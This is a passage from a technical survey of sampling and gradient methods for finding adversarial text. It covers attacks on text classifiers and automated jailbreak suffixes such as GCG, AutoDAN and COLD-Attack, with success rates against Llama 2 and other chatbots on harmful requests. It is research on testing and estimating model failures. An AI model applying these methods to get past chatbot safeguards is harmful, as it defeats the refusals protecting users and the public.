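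The weights have to account for the scores' different scales. If similarity to a question runs from −1 to 1 and another score runs from 0 to 100, equal weights could make a large improvement in similarity count for less than a trivial change in the other score. Each added goal also requires more computation, because every scoring model has to run on every candidate in every round. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov nevertheless report producing a document in under two minutes on one graphics processor.

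The access an attack needs depends on its goal. Scoring similarity requires only the search system's output, while scoring based on a target response requires the chatbot's token probabilities.

### Beam search as a first stage

Most of these searches only add tokens at the end. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) shows why this can be a weakness, using the harmless task of finding short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that tends to respond to one kind of input. One feature in the paper responds to passages about Marvel films, and another to words such as "bit" and "little".

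The score in this task is the feature's activation at the last token. If a feature responds to a single word, a search that only adds tokens to the end will tend to repeat that word, since any other ending scores worse. Changing earlier words might raise the activation further, but this search can't change them. Cardoso and colleagues therefore let their beam search also insert tokens in the middle of the text.

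GCG found stronger text than a simplified BEAST for 56.4% of the 486 features tested. GCG did better on features in the model's early layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones, and the two methods often failed on different features. ADAPT combines them by using beam search to find promising starting texts and then improving these with token swaps, some of which use GCG's gradients. It beat BEAST on 84.0% of the features and GCG on 70.4%.

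ADAPT also runs several beams that don't compete with one another, so variations on one text can't crowd out everything else. Someone testing the railway assistant could start one beam from "Recite" and another from "Imagine". Each beam would have to be smaller for the same amount of computation, but a better start for "Recite" would no longer eliminate "Imagine".

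## Metropolis–Hastings and Gibbs sampling over sentences

Metropolis–Hastings sampling starts from a complete sentence and makes small edits anywhere in it, so it can replace an early word that turns out badly, which most beam searches can't do. After each edit, the sampler compares the scores of the new and old sentences and keeps one of them, partly by chance. Any program that scores whole sentences will work, so the method needs neither gradients nor a prediction of how an unfinished text will end.

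### Accepting or rejecting an edit

Metropolis–Hastings is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw samples by taking a random walk. Each stop on the walk is a sentence, and the next stop depends only on the current one. The walk should visit each sentence in proportion to its score π(x), which could be the product p(x) × p(a | x). From a sentence x, the program proposes an edited sentence x′ with probability g(x′ | x) and accepts it with probability

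A = min( 1, π(x′) × g(x | x′) / ( π(x) × g(x′ | x) ) )

If the sampler rejects the edit, it stays at x and counts x again. The formula uses only the ratio of two scores, so the sampler doesn't need to add up the scores of all possible sentences.

Suppose a tester is attacking a sentiment classifier, and an edit halves the language model's probability for the sentence but raises the classifier's probability of a wrong label from 0.1 to 0.4. The score doubles (0.5 × 4 = 2). If the program is as likely to propose this edit as its reverse, the two g terms cancel and the program always accepts the edit. The reverse edit has a ratio of 0.5, so the program accepts it half the time. In the long run, the walk visits the new sentence twice as often as the old one, in line with their scores. A greedy search would never make the reverse edit, and would get stuck at any sentence that no single edit improves.

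The g terms matter when the program proposes an edit more often than its reverse. If it proposes the edit above 20% of the time from the old sentence, but the reverse only 5% of the time from the new one, the ratio becomes 2 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.5. The program then accepts the edit half the time and always accepts the reverse. Without this correction, a walk between the two sentences would visit the new one eight times as often as the old one, instead of twice.

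These proportions hold only in the long run, and only if some series of edits can turn any sentence into any other. Early samples still resemble the starting sentence, so programs usually discard them as "burn-in".

### Redrawing one word at a time

Gibbs sampling is a special case of Metropolis–Hastings in which the program redraws one word from its probability distribution given all the other words. Suppose the last word of "Describe the 9:15 to York in detail" can only be "detail" or "verse", and the sentence scores 0.01 with "detail" and 0.03 with "verse". Gibbs sampling picks "verse" 75% of the time, whichever word was there before. The program never rejects a redraw. Moving from "detail" to "verse" triples the score, but the program also proposes "verse" three times as often as "detail", so the acceptance ratio is 1.

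An exact redraw takes a lot of computation because the program has to score the sentence with every word in the vocabulary in that position. Gibbs sampling also can't change the number of words.

CGMH (constrained generation by Metropolis–Hastings), a 2018 method by Miao and colleagues, adds insertions and deletions. At each step, the program picks a word at random and, with equal probability, replaces it, deletes it or inserts a word there. A replacement is a Gibbs step limited to a shortlist of words. Two language models, one forward and one backward, produce the shortlist by ruling out words that fit badly with the text on either side. For an insertion, the program adds a placeholder and fills it in the same way.

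In one published run, six edits turned "what movie do you like most" into "which movie do you think is the best". In the paraphrasing experiments, however, fewer than one proposal in twenty changed the number of words. The program accepted all replacements, but only 8% to 11% of insertions and 3% to 5% of deletions.

To write a sentence with required keywords, CGMH starts from the keywords alone and takes about 150 steps to reach a fluent sentence. From "decision", "build" and "home", it produced "The decision is to build a new home." Three volunteers rated the fluency of 100 sentences per method from 0 to 1. CGMH averaged 0.45 with one keyword and 0.65 with four, compared with 0.32 and 0.55 for grid beam search. Miao and colleagues explain that grid beam search suits translation, where the source sentence narrows the choices, but in open-ended writing it often discards the openings that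 a keyword needs.

The starting sentence matters a great deal in practice, although in theory it makes no difference in the long run. When Miao and colleagues started the paraphrasing task from random words, the results were still poor after 100 rounds. This is a minor problem for a tester, who can usually start from an ordinary prompt.

### The Metropolis–Hastings attack on classifiers

Zhang and colleagues, whose *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* adapted CGMH into an attack, used this score:

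π(x) ∝ p(x) × C(wrong label | x)

Here C is the probability that the victim classifier assigns to a chosen wrong label. The attack starts from a sentence that the classifier labels correctly and works through its words in order, proposing replacements, insertions and deletions. In the black-box version, the language models shortlist 30 words for each replacement, and the classifier scores the sentence with each one.

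A white-box version also uses the classifier's gradient to choose the shortlist, favoring words whose embeddings lie in the direction that should make the wrong label more likely. It only replaces words, because Zhang and colleagues found no practical way to compute the right gradient for an insertion or deletion.

They tested both versions on film reviews from IMDB and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. An SNLI classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They compared both versions with a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered sentences and improves it by replacing words. The attacks ran on 1,000 reviews and 500 sentence pairs that the classifiers had labeled correctly.

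| Dataset | Attack | Success | Classifier calls | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic | 98.7% | 1,428 | 421 |
| IMDB | Metropolis–Hastings, black-box | 98.7% | 1,372 | 386 |
| IMDB | Metropolis–Hastings, with gradients | 99.9% | 748 | 375 |
| SNLI | Genetic | 76.8% | 972 | 834 |
| SNLI | Metropolis–Hastings, black-box | 86.6% | 682 | 359 |
| SNLI | Metropolis–Hastings, with gradients | 88.6% | 525 | 332 |

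The IMDB success rates are too close to 100% for a useful comparison, though using gradients nearly halved the number of calls. On SNLI, the gradient version succeeded more often than the genetic attack with about half as many calls. Most of the gain in success came from the sampling method, since the black-box version had already reached 86.6% without gradients.

The gradient version had the lowest perplexity, but readers ranked its text the least fluent on average. Three volunteers ranked 20 SNLI examples from each attack, from 1 (most fluent) to 3 (least fluent). The average ranks were 1.80 for the black-box version, 1.93 for the genetic attack and 2.03 for the gradient version. With so few examples, these differences could be chance. Still, readers noticed no improvement when perplexity fell from 834 to 332. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gradient brought less natural words into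 the shortlist.

In some of the SNLI attacks counted as successes, the classifier's new answer was correct. In one example, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second originally read "a male has a device near his mouth". The gradient version changed this to "a man has a device near his home", and the classifier's answer changed from "follows" to "neither", which is right for the new sentence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can change the meaning. On IMDB, they barred edits to sentiment words such as "great" and negations such as "not", and volunteers confirmed that 97% to 99% of 40 sampled reviews per attack kept their original label. They report no such check for SNLI, so the true success rate there is probably lower than 88.6%.

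Retraining the IMDB classifier on examples from the black-box Metropolis–Hastings attack gave modest protection. The genetic attack's success rate fell from 98.7% to 93.0%, and the black-box version's fell to 95.7%. The gradient version still succeeded 99.7% of the time. Training on the genetic attack's examples didn't protect against either Metropolis–Hastings version. On SNLI, adding 250 examples from the gradient version raised ordinary accuracy from 58.9% to 60.0% with 10,000 training pairs, and from 73.0% to 73.5% with 100,000.

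### How a walk gets stuck

Single-word edits make it hard to move between good sentences that differ in several words, a problem statisticians call poor mixing. To get from "Describe the 9:15 to York in couplets" to "Describe the 9:15 to York in a limerick", the program has to replace one word and insert another. Whichever edit comes first, the result is ungrammatical ("in limerick" or "in a couplets"). If that intermediate sentence scores a thousandth as high as the first prompt, the program will accept it about once in a thousand attempts, even if the two prompts score equally well.

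*Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction* (2020) identifies a weakness of CGMH. When there are several interlocking constraints, the sampler gets trapped at a sentence that breaks them, because none of the sentences one word away is acceptable. The paper adds a tree search to the sampler to address this.

Other methods propose larger edits. *R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021) attacks classifiers by masking three consecutive words and filling the gap with the language model BERT. Its score combines fluency, similarity to the original and progress towards a wrong label. An edit that doesn't help mislead the classifier can therefore be kept if it improves fluency or similarity, and it may contribute to the attack when combined with a later edit. Every ten steps, the program undoes any edits that the attack doesn't need.

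This attack succeeded 63.4% of the time against a BERT classifier of film reviews when the altered review had to stay very similar to the original. CLARE, which masks one word at a time, succeeded 48.4% of the time, and TextFooler 26.0%. But the attack took 15.8 seconds per review, compared with 0.45 for TextFooler. More hardware only partly helps with speed, because each edit starts from the result of the previous one. Xu and colleagues ran 50 copies of each search in parallel, which raises the chance of success but doesn't make any single copy finish sooner.

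In *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) object that Zhang and colleagues' attack has no mechanism to limit the number of changed words. Their sampler also samples this number, and a second sampler then tries to restore original words while still fooling the classifier. In their opening example, the genetic attack changes "I hate thrillers" to "I hate science". Their method replaces only "because" with "as" elsewhere in the review, and the classifier still switches from negative to positive.

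Controllable generation methods also began using stronger language models to generate proposals. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2022) masks a random word, draws a replacement from BERT, and accepts or rejects it using an energy function that combines several scoring models. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) prompts a large language model, Flan-T5-XXL, to rewrite the whole sentence at each step. A single proposal can therefore change several words and the sentence's length, for example by replacing "couplets" with "a limerick".

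### Samplers used as optimisers

Many of these methods don't return samples from the distribution they define. When generating sentences from keywords, Miao and colleagues keep the one with the lowest perplexity. In error correction, they also reject any edit that makes the sentence too improbable, a rule that isn't part of the acceptance formula. The block sampler runs several walks and keeps the result with the lowest energy. Xu and colleagues accept an edit according to the change in score alone, without the g terms. Since BERT proposes common words more often than rare ones, their walk visits sentences with common words more often than the scores justify.

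Zhang and colleagues stop as soon as the classifier's label changes, usually early in the run. If each replacement takes 30 classifier calls, the gradient version's average of 525 calls on SNLI allows only 17 or 18 proposals. The program accepted about 13% of them, or roughly two edits per sentence. Two edits are far too few to make the result independent of the original sentence, so the method is a randomised local search that uses the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance rule. Zhang and colleagues note that stopping early can also leave a sentence incomplete.

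The starting prompt can influence which failures a sampler finds. A tester who wants a single failure can ignore this, but it matters to one who wants to know which kinds of failure are common. Suppose 40 of 50 prompts found this way ask for limericks. Limerick requests may make up most of the high-scoring prompts, or they may just have been a few edits away from the starting prompt.

Some evidence also suggests that accurate sampling produces better text. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) proves that several earlier samplers that use gradients to propose edits converge to the wrong distribution. Samplers that converged to the right one produced more fluent text that better met the constraints.

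### Searching for a prompt and its reply together

A Metropolis–Hastings walk over chatbot prompts can't rely on a judge's yes-or-no verdict, because nearly all prompts would score 0 and the acceptance ratio between two such prompts is undefined. The walk can instead use the probability of a target response or the score from a separate model. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring model that takes another model's internal activations as input.

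A fixed target response is restrictive when the tester can describe a failure but not its wording. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, address this by searching for the prompt x and the reply o together. Their algorithm, ARCA, tries to maximise

φ(x, o) + λ × log p(o | x)

The function φ scores how well the prompt x and reply o show the wanted behavior, such as a French prompt with an English reply. The second term favors replies that the model would give to that prompt. The search succeeds only if greedy decoding from x produces exactly o.

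ARCA updates one token at a time while holding the others fixed, as Gibbs sampling does, but takes the best token it finds instead of drawing one at random. Jones and colleagues chose to maximise because deployed models often use greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always produces a reply if each of its tokens is the most likely at its position, even if the whole reply has a probability of only 5%. A sampler that visited prompt–reply pairs in proportion to their probability might rarely reach it.

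Like greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), ARCA ranks candidate tokens by an estimate and computes exact scores only for the top-ranked ones. A plain gradient is misleading for tokens in the reply because a token's embedding affects only what comes after it. The gradient measures how well a token leads to the rest of the reply but not how likely the model was to write that token, and it is zero for the last token. ARCA computes that likelihood exactly from the model's next-token probabilities and estimates the rest by averaging gradients taken at several random tokens. Later in 2023, AutoDAN also combined next-token probabilities with gradients.

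In one test, the methods searched for prompts that made GPT-2 produce specified three-token phrases from a collection of toxic comments. Among phrases that at least one method could elicit, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29%, and an optimiser that works on a continuous version of the text 4%. In another test, with the names of the 100 US senators as targets, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%. That search also turned up factual errors. For example, GPT-2 completed a prompt about Oklahoma's senator with the name of a senator from Texas.

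The gap between ARCA and AutoPrompt was wider when the search could also change the reply. ARCA found French and German prompts that GPT-2 continued in English, while AutoPrompt found none. But many of ARCA's prompts were barely intelligible, such as the French prompt "faire affluent lieu versdu", which GPT-2 continued with "is of the poor". Jones and colleagues got more natural prompts by adding a perplexity term and fixing the first few words.

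When they used a neural toxicity classifier directly in φ, the search found text that fooled the classifier without being toxic. So they replaced the classifier with a simpler score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens.

Jones and colleagues list controllable generation as related work and cite PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and FUDGE. They see their aim as different because they look for behavior a fixed model already has rather than changing it.

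### Estimating how rare a failure is

Finding one failure doesn't show how often it would happen. Random testing can't estimate that rate for very rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in ten million prompts will almost certainly not appear in the first 100,000. Metropolis–Hastings can help because it draws from a known distribution, provided that the program keeps the g terms in the acceptance ratio.

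Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use importance sampling. A program samples from a distribution q in which the failure is common, then weights each sample by p(x)/q(x), where p is the distribution of ordinary prompts, to correct for the change. Suppose only one prompt makes the railway assistant answer in verse, and it makes up one in 100,000 ordinary prompts. If q produces this prompt half the time, each appearance gets a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. Averaging over all samples gives 0.5 × 0.00002, which is the original one in 100,000. The program can get this estimate from a few dozen samples instead of several hundred thousand.

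Wu and Hilton wanted the probability that a small language model's likeliest next token would be a given token t when the input was random. They defined

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp( M(x) / T )

where M(x) is the model's logit for t and T is a setting called the temperature. This has the same form as the shared formula, with 1/T as the weight. To propose an edit, their program picks a random position, takes the gradient there and draws a replacement that the gradient favors. They based this step on GCG and added the acceptance rule, which turned an optimiser into a sampler. Wu and Hilton describe the task as a special case of controlled text generation, and note that any method for finding bad inputs can become an estimator if a program can compute the weights.

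The tests covered eight kinds of random input, including strings of English words and fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton had used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities of the target tokens, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could use roughly 65,000 runs. The table shows the average error, where 0 is perfect. The simpler sampler in the second column chooses each token independently.

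| Model | Best constant guess | Independent tokens | Metropolis–Hastings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Metropolis–Hastings did worse than a simpler sampler that treats tokens independently on the smallest model, and clearly better on the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which the simpler sampler misses. Results varied by input type, and on Spanish text the simpler sampler was better even on a four-layer model. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. A tester who didn't know such probabilities couldn't make that adjustment.

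The models were tiny, and the behavior was a single token. The method also depends on finding some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. The probability of any particular hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, but no search could find an input that produces it.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied similar estimation to full replies from commercial chatbots, measuring how often random prompts led to extremely long or repetitive replies. Each prompt starts as a short list of random numbers, which a fixed procedure turns into tokens using the embeddings of a separate open model. Metropolis–Hastings then edits the numbers instead of the words, and the method needs only the chatbot's reply.

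The estimate proceeds in stages so that no stage has to estimate a very small probability. Suppose that 10% of random prompts get a reply longer than 200 tokens, 10% of those get one longer than 600, and 30% of those get one longer than 1,000. The share of prompts with replies over 1,000 tokens is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. At each later stage, the sampler starts from the prompts whose replies passed the last threshold and edits them to find more, keeping an edit only if the new reply also passes.

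Eshra and colleagues found extreme replies in all ten open models they tested, and in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities depended heavily on which open model supplied the embeddings. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a way to compare chatbots under the same conditions, not as estimates of what happens in ordinary use. Prompts assembled from random points in embedding space are unlikely to resemble what users type.

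### Sampling replies instead of prompts

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the method of Zhao and colleagues, is related, but it usually keeps the prompt fixed and samples the model's replies, favoring those with a chosen property. A tester could use it to study the rare cases where the railway assistant answers an ordinary timetable question in verse, but not to learn which questions make verse more likely.

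The method writes a batch of replies from left to right. After each token, it weights every unfinished reply, then redraws the batch at random so that promising replies get copied and weak ones tend to disappear. This resembles beam search, except that the surviving texts are chosen randomly. The weights come from a "twist function", a learned function that predicts how well an unfinished reply will turn out, much as FUDGE's classifier does. Because the last step uses the real score of the finished reply, poor predictions make the results noisier but don't bias the method's estimate of how common the property is.

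*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also keeps the prompt fixed and uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to it. The samples come from an altered copy of the model that gives such replies more often. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Such rare replies matter even for prompts that look safe in testing, because a widely used chatbot may receive the same question many thousands of times.

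### Gibbs sampling with a large language model

A true Gibbs step requires the probability of a word given the text on both sides of it, but most large language models only predict what comes next. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) avoids this problem for descriptions made up of separate facts. To resample a cat's coat, for example, the program lists the cat's age, breed and hours of sleep in random order, ends with "Coat" and lets the model fill in the value. It then repeats the process for another fact.

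The model's answers may not all fit a single distribution over cats. For example, its probabilities for coat given breed may conflict with those for breed given coat. Choi and colleagues point out that the walk still settles into one stable distribution, a compromise among the model's answers, as long as every value always has some chance of appearing. The program can also redraw several facts together, which helps when they are so closely linked that changing one alone would produce an unlikely combination.

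In one experiment, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for random whole numbers from 0 to 99. The model strongly favored some numbers when asked for one at a time. It covered the range better when asked for a long list, but each number depended on the ones before it. Gibbs sampling reduced both the bias and the dependence in the base model, but the instruction-tuned version remained biased.

This work has no adversarial aim, but a tester who wants varied prompts could use the same approach, describing each prompt by its topic, tone, length and form and redrawing one of these at a time. Changing the form from "couplets" to "limerick" would be a single step, with no ungrammatical sentence in between. The tester would still need to add a score for how the victim responds, since the language model's probabilities alone lead only to typical prompts.

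## Gradient-based sampling over soft text and embeddings

A Metropolis–Hastings walk that changes one word at a time has trouble moving between good sentences that differ in several words. Gradient-based samplers avoid this by making small adjustments to every position in a text at once. However, for most of the search, the text consists of numbers that don't correspond to actual words.

### Why a gradient needs a stand-in for tokens

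Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient only to choose candidate token swaps, because a token can't change slightly. Gradient-based samplers instead replace each token with a list of numbers that can change gradually, and follow the gradient to improve these numbers over hundreds or thousands of steps.

This works because the layers that receive a token's embedding accept any list of numbers of the right length. For example, half the embedding of "train" plus half the embedding of "bus" is a valid input, although nobody could type it.

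The difficulty is turning the numbers back into tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, whose embeddings are the single numbers −1 and +1, and the target value is 0. The search finds an equal mixture, whose embedding is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0, so its squared error is 0. Discretisation then has to replace the mixture with one of the two tokens. Either token has a squared error of 1, which is worse than any mixture of the two.

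Drawing each word of a soft text separately can also combine words that don't belong together. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" would work equally well in a prompt. The search may settle on an equal mix of "New" and "Los" in one position and of "York" and "Angeles" in the next. Drawing the two words separately will then produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

### Logits, embeddings and distributions

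COLD (Qin et al., 2022) stores a logit for every vocabulary token at every position. At each position, the model receives an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities computed from the logits. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a soft sequence of twenty positions has about a million logits.

*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) introduces MuCoLa, which instead stores one embedding per position, or 1,280 numbers for GPT-2 Large. MuCoLa could generate texts of up to 500 tokens, while a version that stored logits ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens, even on the largest GPU tested.

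After every step, MuCoLa replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. When Kumar and colleagues skipped this replacement, most of the low-energy results were garbled. But the replacement can erase progress. In the two-token example, suppose the search starts at −1 and the gradient pushes it up by 0.3. The result, −0.7, is still closest to −1, so MuCoLa moves it back there, and the same thing happens at the next step. MuCoLa adds random noise to each step, which helps the search escape.

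*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, which deals with this by keeping a continuous copy of the embeddings. PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens but applies it to the continuous copy, which moves from −1 to −0.7, −0.4, −0.1 and then +0.2, where the nearest token changes to +1. The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. Because PEZ measures the loss only on real tokens, a low loss can't come from a mixture of tokens. However, its gradient is still a linear estimate, and the basic algorithm doesn't check that the new token is better than the old one.

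Wen and colleagues built PEZ to find prompts for image generators and text classifiers. Given a picture, PEZ found eight tokens that made an image generator produce a similar picture. One prompt mixed gibberish with "milkyway" and "campfire", its picture's two main elements. On one image collection, PEZ's prompts scored 0.697 for similarity between the original and generated pictures, while eight optimised embeddings that were never converted to tokens scored 0.408. The embeddings did worse even though the model used for the search and the image generator shared a text encoder, so real tokens may also transfer better.

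*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles et al., 2021) introduced GBDA, which searches for a probability distribution over texts. Like COLD, GBDA stores a logit for every token at every position. Before each evaluation, it uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the logits, divides them by a temperature and applies softmax. If two tokens have equal logits and the noise favors one by 1, a temperature of 10 gives probabilities of about 52% and 48%, so the model's input is a blend of the two tokens rather than real text. A temperature of 0.1 gives one token more than 99.99%. At low temperatures, the input is therefore close to real text, and the gradient still exists.

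GBDA attacks classifiers by combining a penalty for the correct label with terms for fluency and similarity to the original text. It then draws up to 100 texts from the fitted distribution until one fools the classifier, because a low loss on soft text doesn't guarantee that every draw will work. On a news dataset, it reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. Texts drawn from distributions fitted to a GPT-2 classifier also fooled the BERT classifier, reducing its accuracy to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries. BERT-Attack, a black-box method that queried the BERT classifier directly, reduced its accuracy to 10.6% with 213 queries.

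One news article that GBDA altered originally reported that the European Commission was about to approve accession talks with Turkey. With the fluency term, GBDA changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and the second "Turkey" to "Barcelona", and the classifier's label changed from world news to business. This version is readable but no longer reports the same event. Without the fluency term, the altered text included the non-word "accessrage".

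GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. Retokenizing the finished text changed about 2% of the tokens (for example, "jui" and "cy" became "juic" and "y"), and the reported accuracies already include the effect of these changes.

### How COLD decoding works

COLD starts with an energy function, a weighted sum in which each fᵢ measures how well the soft sequence ỹ meets one constraint:

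E(ỹ) = −Σ λᵢ × fᵢ(ỹ)

It then repeats the following update, in which η is the step size and ∇E is the gradient of the energy:

ỹ ← ỹ − η × ∇E(ỹ) + random noise

Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each gradient step. In the two-token example, where the energy is x², the gradient at x = 1 is 2. A step size of 0.1 moves x to 0.8, and the noise might then move it to 0.9 or 0.7. The noise sometimes lets the search leave the nearest local minimum of the energy function and find a lower one, whereas a search without noise would stay there.

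COLD's fluency term compares each soft position with what a language model predicts from the soft positions before it:

f(ỹ) = Σ over positions t, Σ over tokens v, of p(v | ỹ₁, …, ỹₜ₋₁) × log q(v at t)

Here p is the language model's probability and q is the soft sequence's own. If the model gives "late" a probability of 0.7 and "full" 0.3 after "The train was", a soft position with the same probabilities gets a penalty of 0.61, and one with 0.1 and 0.9 gets 1.64. The penalty is lowest when the two distributions match, so a position with all its weight on "late" gets a higher penalty than one split 0.7 and 0.3. The fluency term therefore favors mixtures of tokens, and the soft sequence won't turn into ordinary text by itself. GBDA's fluency term swaps the roles of p and q, and is lowest when all the weight is on the most likely token.

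The future-token term handles text that comes after the gap. In "The ___ has eight legs", the missing word has to make the rest of the sentence likely:

f(ỹ) = log p("has eight legs" | "The", ỹ)

The gradient of this term carries information from the end of the sentence back to the gap. A right-to-left language model can provide a second fluency term, and another term rewards overlap with given words or phrases.

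Qin and colleagues tested COLD on stories with a missing middle sentence. One story began "Arnold was scared of cats" and ended "Arnold dumped his girlfriend." A left-to-right method that ignored the ending generated a sentence saying Arnold was afraid of the dark. COLD generated "He had girlfriend who was a cat lover", which is slightly ungrammatical but explains the ending. Across 200 stories, readers rated COLD's overall coherence 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.70 for the left-to-right method. They rated its grammar lower, at 4.44 compared with 4.57.

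### Turning the soft sequence into words

The simplest way to discretise a soft sequence is to take the token with the highest logit at each position. Qin and colleagues found that the result often wasn't fluent, because the constraints had changed different positions in conflicting ways. COLD instead goes through the sequence from left to right. At each position, it takes the k tokens most likely to follow the text chosen so far, according to the language model, and picks the one with the highest logit in the soft sequence.

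This limits how far the text can stray from ordinary language, but the list depends only on the words to the left. After "The", a short list might not include "spider", even if the words that follow are "has eight legs". On some tasks, COLD therefore adds required words to the list. When k rose from 2 to 100, the grammar rating fell from 4.38 to 3.80. Coherence with the following sentence rose from 2.88 to 3.09 at k = 10 and then levelled off, while overall coherence hardly changed.

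The results for required keywords show a similar trade-off. The table includes NeuroLogic, the beam-search method for required words. Readers rated fluency on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Method | Required words used, average | Perplexity | Readers' fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic | 3.30 | 28.6 | 2.53 |
| COLD | 4.24 | 55.0 | 2.07 |
| MuCoLa | 4.49 | 23.5 | 2.29 |

The gradient methods included more of the words, but readers preferred NeuroLogic's sentences. They did so even though MuCoLa's had a lower perplexity.

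COLD's users have to set the constraint weights λ by hand. MuCoLa's users set thresholds instead, such as a classifier probability below 0.01. A constraint's weight grows while the text misses its threshold and shrinks towards zero once the text meets it, so the search can return to improving fluency. This would suit a tester who wants the most natural prompt that makes the target response at least 50% likely. MuCoLa handles conflicting constraints poorly, failing about 90% of the time when Kumar and colleagues asked for positive text containing a typically negative word, or the reverse.

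As with PPLM, two models must share a vocabulary to work together. MuCoLa also requires them to share an embedding table, so Kumar and colleagues trained their classifiers on GPT-2's embeddings. A tester who can't retrain the victim model will usually have to use it as the generator too. MuCoLa was 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary left-to-right generation. Both COLD and MuCoLa fix the length of the text in advance, although COLD can have the language model finish the last sentence.

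### What COLD-Attack added

COLD-Attack (Guo, Yu et al., 2024) adapts COLD to search for adversarial prompts, keeping its soft sequence, Langevin update and discretisation. It adds one energy term, −log p(target response | prompt), which is GCG's loss. This term has the same form as the future-token term COLD uses when filling in the middle of a story, with the opening of the victim model's reply in place of the story's ending.

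The new term works alongside whatever other constraints a tester chooses. Suppose that the railway assistant's tester wants a sentence that fits between "Describe the 9:15 to York." and "Keep it under fifty words." If the new sentence is y, the energy is

E(y) = λ₁ × (−log p(target response | before + y + after)) + λ₂ × (fluency penalty for before + y + after)

A left-to-right method chooses the first word of y before the rest of the sentence is written, so it can't yet check whether y will lead naturally into the closing instruction. In COLD-Attack, that instruction influences every word of y from the first step. AutoDAN, the token-by-token attack by Zhu and colleagues, makes its text follow smoothly from the request but doesn't account for what comes afterwards.

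Guo, Yu and colleagues tested this arrangement on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The closing instruction specified the tone, keywords, format or style of the reply. GPT-4 judged whether the attack succeeded, and the table gives averages over these four kinds of instruction.

| Method | Attack success | Closing instruction followed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 15% | 16% | – |
| GCG | 47% | 32% | 2,384 |
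| AutoDAN | 70% | 48% | 141 |
| COLD-Attack | 85% | 68% | 61 |

Paraphrasing is also hard for left-to-right methods. The first half of a good paraphrase expresses only half of the original meaning, so it would get a low similarity score even if the finished paraphrase would score well. COLD-Attack compares complete texts, using the cosine similarity of their average token embeddings. But averaging ignores word order, so "the train from York to Leeds" and "the train from Leeds to York" count as identical.

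On Llama 2, 74% of COLD-Attack's paraphrased requests succeeded, compared with 2% to 4% for three ordinary paraphrasing methods. Those methods weren't designed to change the victim model's answer, so the experiment shows that ordinary rewording has little effect on Llama 2, but not that COLD-Attack beats a left-to-right search with the same goal.

### The main comparison

The main experiment used 50 harmful requests and four open chatbots from 2023: Vicuna, Guanaco, Mistral and Llama 2, each with about 7 billion parameters. Each attack added text after the request. The table gives the results for Llama 2, the hardest of the four to attack when no text was added. "No refusal" means the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and "judged success" means GPT-4 judged the attack successful.

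| Method | No refusal | Judged success | Perplexity | Minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 4% | 4% | – | – |
| GBDA | 10% | 8% | 14,758 | 8 |
| PEZ | 18% | 8% | 7,307 | 8 |
| GCG | 90% | 68% | 5,740 | 235 |
| GCG with perplexity penalty | 82% | 28% | 1,142 | 242 |
| AutoDAN | 92% | 68% | 152 | 353 |
| COLD-Attack | 92% | 66% | 25 | 15 |

The difference between 66% and 68% is one request out of 50. COLD-Attack matched GCG and AutoDAN with far more predictable text and in much less time. Across the four chatbots, it averaged about 20 minutes per request, compared with 3.2 hours for GCG. Each COLD-Attack step requires one gradient computation per text, whereas GCG also has to run the victim on hundreds of candidate swaps.

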